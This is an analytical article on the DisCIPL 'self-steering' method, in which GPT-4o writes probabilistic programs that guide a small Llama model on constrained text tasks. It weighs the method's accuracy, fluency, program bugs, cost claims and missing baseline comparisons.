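Resampling improved fluency. SMC's texts scored higher than IS's on 11 of the 13 tasks, and its poems scored 8.8 against 6.2 for IS. This is expected, because resampling favours the openings that are most natural according to the prior.

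RS beat SMC on given words, banned words, the grant abstract and the itinerary, most clearly on the itinerary, where it scored 0.70 to SMC's 0.30. On all of these except the grant abstract, Llama alone succeeded at least a quarter of the time, so a run with 8 to 32 attempts was likely to include a valid text. With RS, the Planner also had less code to get wrong. A system that first tried plain sampling with a check, and wrote a full search program only if that failed, might therefore do better than any of the three versions.

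Beam search did not help Llama, which averaged 0.04 on sentences with or without it. Grand and colleagues suggest that the most probable text is not much more likely than other text to obey the rules.

### More particles

The researchers ran SMC with more and more particles, up to the maximum for each set of tasks. On several tasks, adding particles barely changed accuracy because the programs guaranteed valid text even with one. On sentences, the extra particles raised the coherency scores instead.

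On the task with three given words, accuracy fell once N exceeded 8 because the Planner's programs usually resampled after every word, which tended to drop particles that had just used a required word.

These results support one argument for test-time computation, that how a model uses it can matter far more than how much it uses. They give less support to the idea that accuracy keeps rising with more computation. They also provide little evidence about how GPT-4o would scale, because its accuracy in these tests could not benefit from additional samples.

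### Comparisons that are missing

The paper's abstract describes DisCIPL as better than standard best-of-N sampling. The experiments support this for Llama on tasks where it almost never succeeds unaided. They don't test best-of-N sampling with GPT-4o, which could have written 32 sentences, run a check() method on each and returned one that passed. The Planner was already writing these checks, and they agreed closely with the benchmark's own checks.

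A rough calculation suggests that this would be a strong competitor. The table uses the formula for repeated sampling, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, with N = 32, assuming that GPT-4o has the same chance p of success on every request of a given type.

| Sentence task | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, 32 attempts with a perfect check | DisCIPL, SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of characters | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
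| Words in fixed positions | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| No long words | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Three given words | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The figures for 32 attempts are upper limits, because repetition helps less with harder requests. For Llama on the task with three given words, the same formula predicts almost 100%, but RS reached 78%. GPT-4o might therefore fall below DisCIPL on average, and 32 attempts would cost more than running Llama. But GPT-4o's sentences would probably read better, and producing them would not require a probabilistic programming library.

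GPT-4o could also use ordinary code to revise its work. For example, if a Python check showed that a sentence had 17 words, it could add one and run the check again. *CodeSteer* (2025) suggests this approach might help. It used a specially trained model to guide GPT-4o in choosing between code and text, with additional checks on the answers. GPT-4o's average score on 37 tasks rose from 53.3 to 86.4, above o1's 82.7. However, the guide had seen 28 of those tasks in training, and the result does not show how well GPT-4o would do on COLLIE.

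A simpler comparison would let GPT-4o reason in writing before it answers. Grand and colleagues' released code includes a setting for this, but the April results cover only direct answers. Without that comparison, the experiments cannot separate the benefit of DisCIPL's programs from the benefit of letting GPT-4o reason in writing at all.

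## Program errors, cost and use on other problems

One comparison in the paper isolates the quality of the Planner's programs. Grand and colleagues repeated the DisCIPL runs with the expert program for the task type added to the prompt. The Planner no longer had to devise the search, but it still had to adapt the expert program, which they had written for a single request, for example by changing the required words or the sentence length.

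### The gap to the expert programs

With the expert program visible, the published SMC averages rise from 0.81 to 0.94 on sentences, from 0.88 to 0.89 on paragraphs and from 0.42 to 0.70 on PUZZLES. The paragraph figures again depend mostly on nine easy requests. If every task counts equally, the sentence average rises from 0.76 to 0.90 and the paragraph average from 0.69 to 0.85, which would put DisCIPL ahead of GPT-4o's 0.80 on paragraphs.

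The table shows results for SMC. An error means that the run still failed after three tries.

| Task | Pass@1, Planner's own program | Pass@1, expert program in the prompt | Error rate, Planner's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of characters | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Words in fixed positions | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Minimum length, no long words | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Three given words | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
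| Same first word | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Banned words | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Sentences within a length range | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Minimum number of long sentences | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Given last words | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Poem | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Grant abstract | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ingredients list | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Itinerary | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

On two tasks, crashes and timeouts explain nearly all the failures. The Planner's program for sentences without long words produced a valid result whenever it ran. Other programs finished, but their output still broke the rules. For paragraphs with given last words, only 1% of the runs ended in an error, but only 20% succeeded.

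Better programs also produced more fluent text. The average coherency score on PUZZLES rose from 6.4 to 8.0, and the score for sentences without long words rose from 5.0 to 7.8, slightly above o1's 7.3. Crashed runs, which leave no finished text to rate, may account for some of the difference. Even so, the small Follower is probably not the only cause of DisCIPL's awkward sentences.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models write code much more reliably, so a current Planner might close much of this gap. It would not fix everything, since even with an expert program to copy, DisCIPL scored 0.67 on including three given words, while GPT-4o scored 0.96 with no program.

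### Crashes and silent bugs

According to the published averages, errors remained after three tries in 6% of COLLIE sentence runs, 2% of COLLIE paragraph runs and 18% of PUZZLES runs. Weighting each task equally changes the COLLIE figures to 4% for sentences and 8% for paragraphs. Sending the traceback to the Planner fixed about half of the initial errors on the second try, and the third try helped less.

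Most errors were impossible masks or timeouts. A mask is impossible when it leaves the Follower no token to choose, as when a program requires punctuation while another mask still blocks it. Timeouts usually came from an infinite loop or from a step() method that never ended the text.

Grand and colleagues also show two programs with bugs that produce no traceback. The first is meant to generate a sentence of exactly 102 characters. It correctly limits each token to the remaining space until the text reaches 102 characters, but then it forces the model to add a punctuation mark, so every sentence is one character too long.

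The second program is for a paragraph of five sentences ending in "offices", "door", "Oxford", "College" and "initially". It generates words until one matches the required ending, using this test:

```python
if word.strip().lower() == target_last_word:
```

The code converts the Follower's word to lower case but leaves the target as "Oxford", so the two can never match. The Follower completes two sentences and then keeps adding words to the third until it reaches the 256-token limit and the program eliminates the particle. The same test would fail on any name, including "Wisconsin" in the paper's sample request for this task.

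Grand and colleagues plan to show the Planner the generated texts as well as the error messages. A model shown a 103-character sentence would have a good chance of finding the fault.

Two later works support the idea of richer feedback. Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2026) report in *RefineStat* that small language models often make errors in both syntax and meaning when they write probabilistic programs. Their system blocks invalid distributions and badly formed parameters during generation. *Grammar Constrained LLM Generation for Reliable and Efficient Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026), a workshop presentation of the same system, adds that it guides repairs with statistical diagnostics, which can expose problems in a program that runs without crashing.

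The other account comes from CircleCI, which sells automated software testing. In *AI agents know the popular DSLs. Here's how to teach them yours*, Steyert-Woods (2026) describes how models working in little-known configuration languages write code that parses correctly but contains subtle mistakes. He let Claude see how the compiler interpreted the code after every edit. Claude then converted his team's configuration in one pass, deleting more than 5,000 lines, and the result worked on its first run. This is one success reported by a vendor, but LLaMPPL presents the same difficulty. Few examples of it exist, so GPT-4o had to learn it from a tutorial in the prompt.

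### Is the reasoning verifiable?

"Self-Steering Language Models" promises "new forms of verifiable and efficient reasoning" in its abstract. The argument for calling the reasoning verifiable is that the Planner writes it as a short program. A programmer can read the program, run it on test inputs and find the line that causes a fault, as the two examples show. A long chain of thought can't be checked this way, because the final answer need not follow from the text before it.

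However, readable comments can mislead. In the 102-character program, the Planner describes its strategy as filling the remaining length, forcing punctuation and then ending. This sounds correct, but the punctuation comes too late, and a reader has to count characters through the code to notice. A user who can't program would gain little from seeing the code.

The generated check() methods offer a more practical safeguard, and they agreed closely with the benchmark's own checks on all three sets of tasks. Grand and colleagues write that DisCIPL "knows when it is wrong". A one-line check comparing the text's length with 102 would catch the first bug, because it doesn't depend on the faulty step. A system could then withhold the sentence or ask for a new program.

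The same model writes both methods, though, so both can contain the same misreading. Close agreement with the benchmark suggests that this was uncommon on these tasks, where the rules were explicit, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary requests.

Alane Suhr, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who was not involved in the project, told MIT EECS that it presents "opportunities to explore transparency, interpretability, and controllability of model outputs". Her wording is suitably cautious, since the program exposes the rules and the search plan, but the Follower's choice of each free word remains as opaque as in any other language model.

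### What the 80% saving includes

The April paper contains no cost figures. MIT EECS later reported that DisCIPL's reasoning was 40.1% shorter than o1's and cost 80.2% less, because Python is more compact than reasoning in prose and the Followers are 1,000 to 10,000 times cheaper per token than comparable reasoning models.

If both percentages describe the same runs, DisCIPL used 59.9% as many reasoning tokens and cost 19.8% as much overall, so each token also cost less, about a third as much.

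The Followers probably contribute very little to the bill. With 32 particles and two prompts, the software makes about 64 Follower evaluations for each position in the sentence. At a thousandth of the price, these cost about 6% as much as one token from a reasoning model, and at a ten-thousandth, about 0.6%. Most of the expense is therefore the Planner, which has to read the tutorial and several example programs before it writes anything. If it needs T tries, and the finished program then produces M texts, the Planner's cost per text is:

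T × (cost of reading the prompt + cost of writing the program) / M

On COLLIE, M is effectively 1, because almost every request has its own words or numbers and needs its own program. A company that wanted thousands of product descriptions in the same format could spread the cost of one program over all of them. DisCIPL would then be far cheaper than any method that calls a large model each time, and the company could inspect the program before using it. This may be the method's best commercial use, but the experiments did not test it.

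MIT EECS does not break down the saving, so it is unclear whether it covers the long prompt, the repeated tries and the time on a graphics processor (GPU). GPU time could matter because the released code runs the Follower on the user's own GPU, where the cost depends on running time and how busy the machine is. A program stuck in a loop can occupy the GPU until it reaches the time limit. Suhr also said the approach lowers latency by generating text in parallel, but the April paper reports no measured response times.

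The comparison with o1 also leaves out differences in accuracy. If the 80.2% saving applied equally to every set of tasks and a perfect check discarded the invalid texts, DisCIPL would still cost about 75% less than o1 per valid sentence (0.198 × 0.96/0.76 ≈ 0.25) and about 61% less per valid PUZZLES answer. DisCIPL costs more than GPT-4o alone, because the same model reads a much longer prompt and writes a whole program instead of one sentence. It also gives worse results on requests that GPT-4o can already handle, such as including three given words.

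The cost saving figure also does not carry over to current models. Prices have changed since o1, developers can train reasoning models to use shorter chains of thought, and a better Planner would need fewer tries. Any of these could make the saving much larger or smaller.

There is separate evidence that sharing work between large and small models can save money. In *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested COPE, in which the plan is a sentence or two of ordinary English. A small model first writes a goal and answers eight times. If at least three-quarters of the answers agree, COPE returns the majority answer. If not, a large model writes a guideline and the small model tries again, with the threshold lowered to one half. If that also fails, the large model solves the problem itself.

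On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, COPE with a 2.4-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o scored 75.8%. GPT-4o alone scored 75.2%, and COPE cost 45% less. With a weaker small model, COPE matched GPT-4o and saved 26%. On the much harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the small model alone solved 3% of the problems and the saving fell to about 5%. Lee and colleagues treated the small models as free, so these cost figures also exclude GPU time.

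DisCIPL could escalate in a similar way. It would start with plain sampling, move to a search program if every text failed check(), and then move to a reasoning model if every text failed again. Agreement between answers would not work as the signal to escalate, because two valid sentences rarely match.

### Requests that code cannot fully express

DisCIPL's Planner only has to write code, so a commercial model that returns only text is sufficient. For the Follower, the software needs access to token probabilities, including those of tokens the model did not choose, and must be able to restrict which tokens it can choose. Open models allow this, but many commercial services provide few or none of these probabilities, which limits who can use their strongest models as Followers.

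The need to state rules formally is a harder limit. Andreas hopes that turning text generation into code will bring "the same kinds of efficiency gains and guarantees" as in mathematics and robotics, but such a guarantee covers only the formal statement. Even in mathematics, a model can mistranslate a theorem into formal language and a computer can still verify the proof. Much of what readers want from writing, such as a persuasive argument or a warm tone, has no accepted formal definition.

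The researchers intend to test such fuzzy preferences, and the framework already has room for them. A program can multiply a particle's weight by any score, including a rating from another language model. If s(x) is the rating of a finished text, the target becomes:

g(x) ∝ p(x) · s(x) · 1[x obeys the program's rules]

A program that rates unfinished text has to avoid counting the same quality several times. Suppose a judge rates a three-line poem 0.5 after its first line, 0.6 after the second and 0.9 after the third. Multiplying all three ratings gives 0.27, because the early ratings lower the final score. Multiplying the first rating by the ratio of each later rating to the one before it gives 0.5 × (0.6/0.5) × (0.9/0.6) = 0.9, the rating of the finished poem.

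Using a model as a judge lets the search take preferences into account, but it loses much of the appeal of an exact check. The judge's accuracy limits the quality of the output, and a search over many candidates tends to find texts that the judge overrates. In the paper, GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's PUZZLES answers almost the same as o1's, so a cheap model may be a poor choice of judge.

### Mathematics

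Grand told MIT EECS that the method could extend to mathematical reasoning, where answers are harder to verify. A problem from Lee and colleagues illustrates a further difficulty. Someone has seven bags with equal numbers of coins, finds another bag with 53, and redistributes all the coins evenly over the eight bags. The total is now more than 200. What is the smallest number of coins the person could have started with?

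With x coins in each bag, 7x + 53 must exceed 200 and be divisible by 8. A few lines of Python can try each value of x and stop at 29, which puts 203 coins in the original seven bags. The Planner would then have solved the problem, leaving the Follower nothing to do. For a problem that code cannot easily search, such as an unfamiliar proof, the Follower would have to do the difficult reasoning. DisCIPL's division of labour works best on problems between these two cases, where code can specify the form of an answer and a small model can fill it in.

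Results from Lee and colleagues suggest how much a plan alone can help. They tested Llama-3.2-1B, the same small model as in DisCIPL, on MATH-500. The columns show which model wrote the plan, and the scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Model solving the problem | No plan | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 76.2 | 70.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.8 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 32.8 |
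| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.2 | 36.4 | 26.0 | 23.2 |

GPT-4o-mini's plans raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 25.2% to 36.4%, closing less than a quarter of the gap to GPT-4o-mini's own score. But on COLLIE sentence tasks, the same small model scored well above GPT-4o when using DisCIPL. The two results are only loosely comparable, because a brief English plan gives far less control than a program. Still, they are consistent with the view that a plan helps most when each remaining step is easy.

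Mathematics may also need a different search method. SMC only moves forward, so it can't recover a promising opening that resampling has dropped. Grand and colleagues suggest that DisCIPL could add Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to an earlier branch, or iterative editing, in which a model revises a complete draft.

### One model as Planner and Follower

The name "self-steering" best fits a system in which one model plays both roles, but in the main experiments GPT-4o steers a model from another company. The researchers want to try the single-model version, and they suggest that it could improve by learning from its own successful programs or by building a library of reusable code.

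In the same table, GPT-4o-mini gained 2.4 points from its own plans, while both Llama models did worse with their own plans than with none. Llama-3.2-1B did improve to 30.2% when Lee and colleagues asked it to state only the goal and leave out the method. A DisCIPL program is much harder to write than either kind of plan, so a one-billion-parameter model would be unlikely to write one reliably. A model large enough to do so would be expensive to run as the Follower, especially in 32 copies, and MIT EECS reports that the team considers experiments with the largest models costly.

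With training, a smaller model can steer larger ones. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a critic with 8 billion parameters on examples from a stronger model and used it to guide larger coding agents while they worked. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software bugs, the critic raised the agents' success rates by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One agent with 80 billion parameters went from 20.8% to 25.2%, and its cost per problem fell from $0.11 to $0.04 because it took fewer steps. The critic could respond to the agent's work so far, whereas DisCIPL's Planner finishes its program before the Follower starts writing.

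Another recent approach places the helper code inside the small model. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Weight-Space Micromachines*, had AI agents write small modules into the weights of a frozen model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model's score on IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, rose from 13% to 35% without training. After reinforcement learning, the version with modules scored 48% and the version without them 46%. For rules that recur often enough to train on, a small model may be able to learn much of what outside code provides. The case for DisCIPL is stronger for unusual requests that nobody has trained the model to handle.

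No other research group appears to have published a replication of DisCIPL. Grand and colleagues released their code, and a user can replace either the Planner or the Follower by changing one setting, so the main practical barrier to replication is low. Grand, Tenenbaum and Andreas have since written a paper with Valerio Pepe on agents that explore and act like people. ML Anthology's *Grand, Gabriel* page lists it for ICLR 2026.
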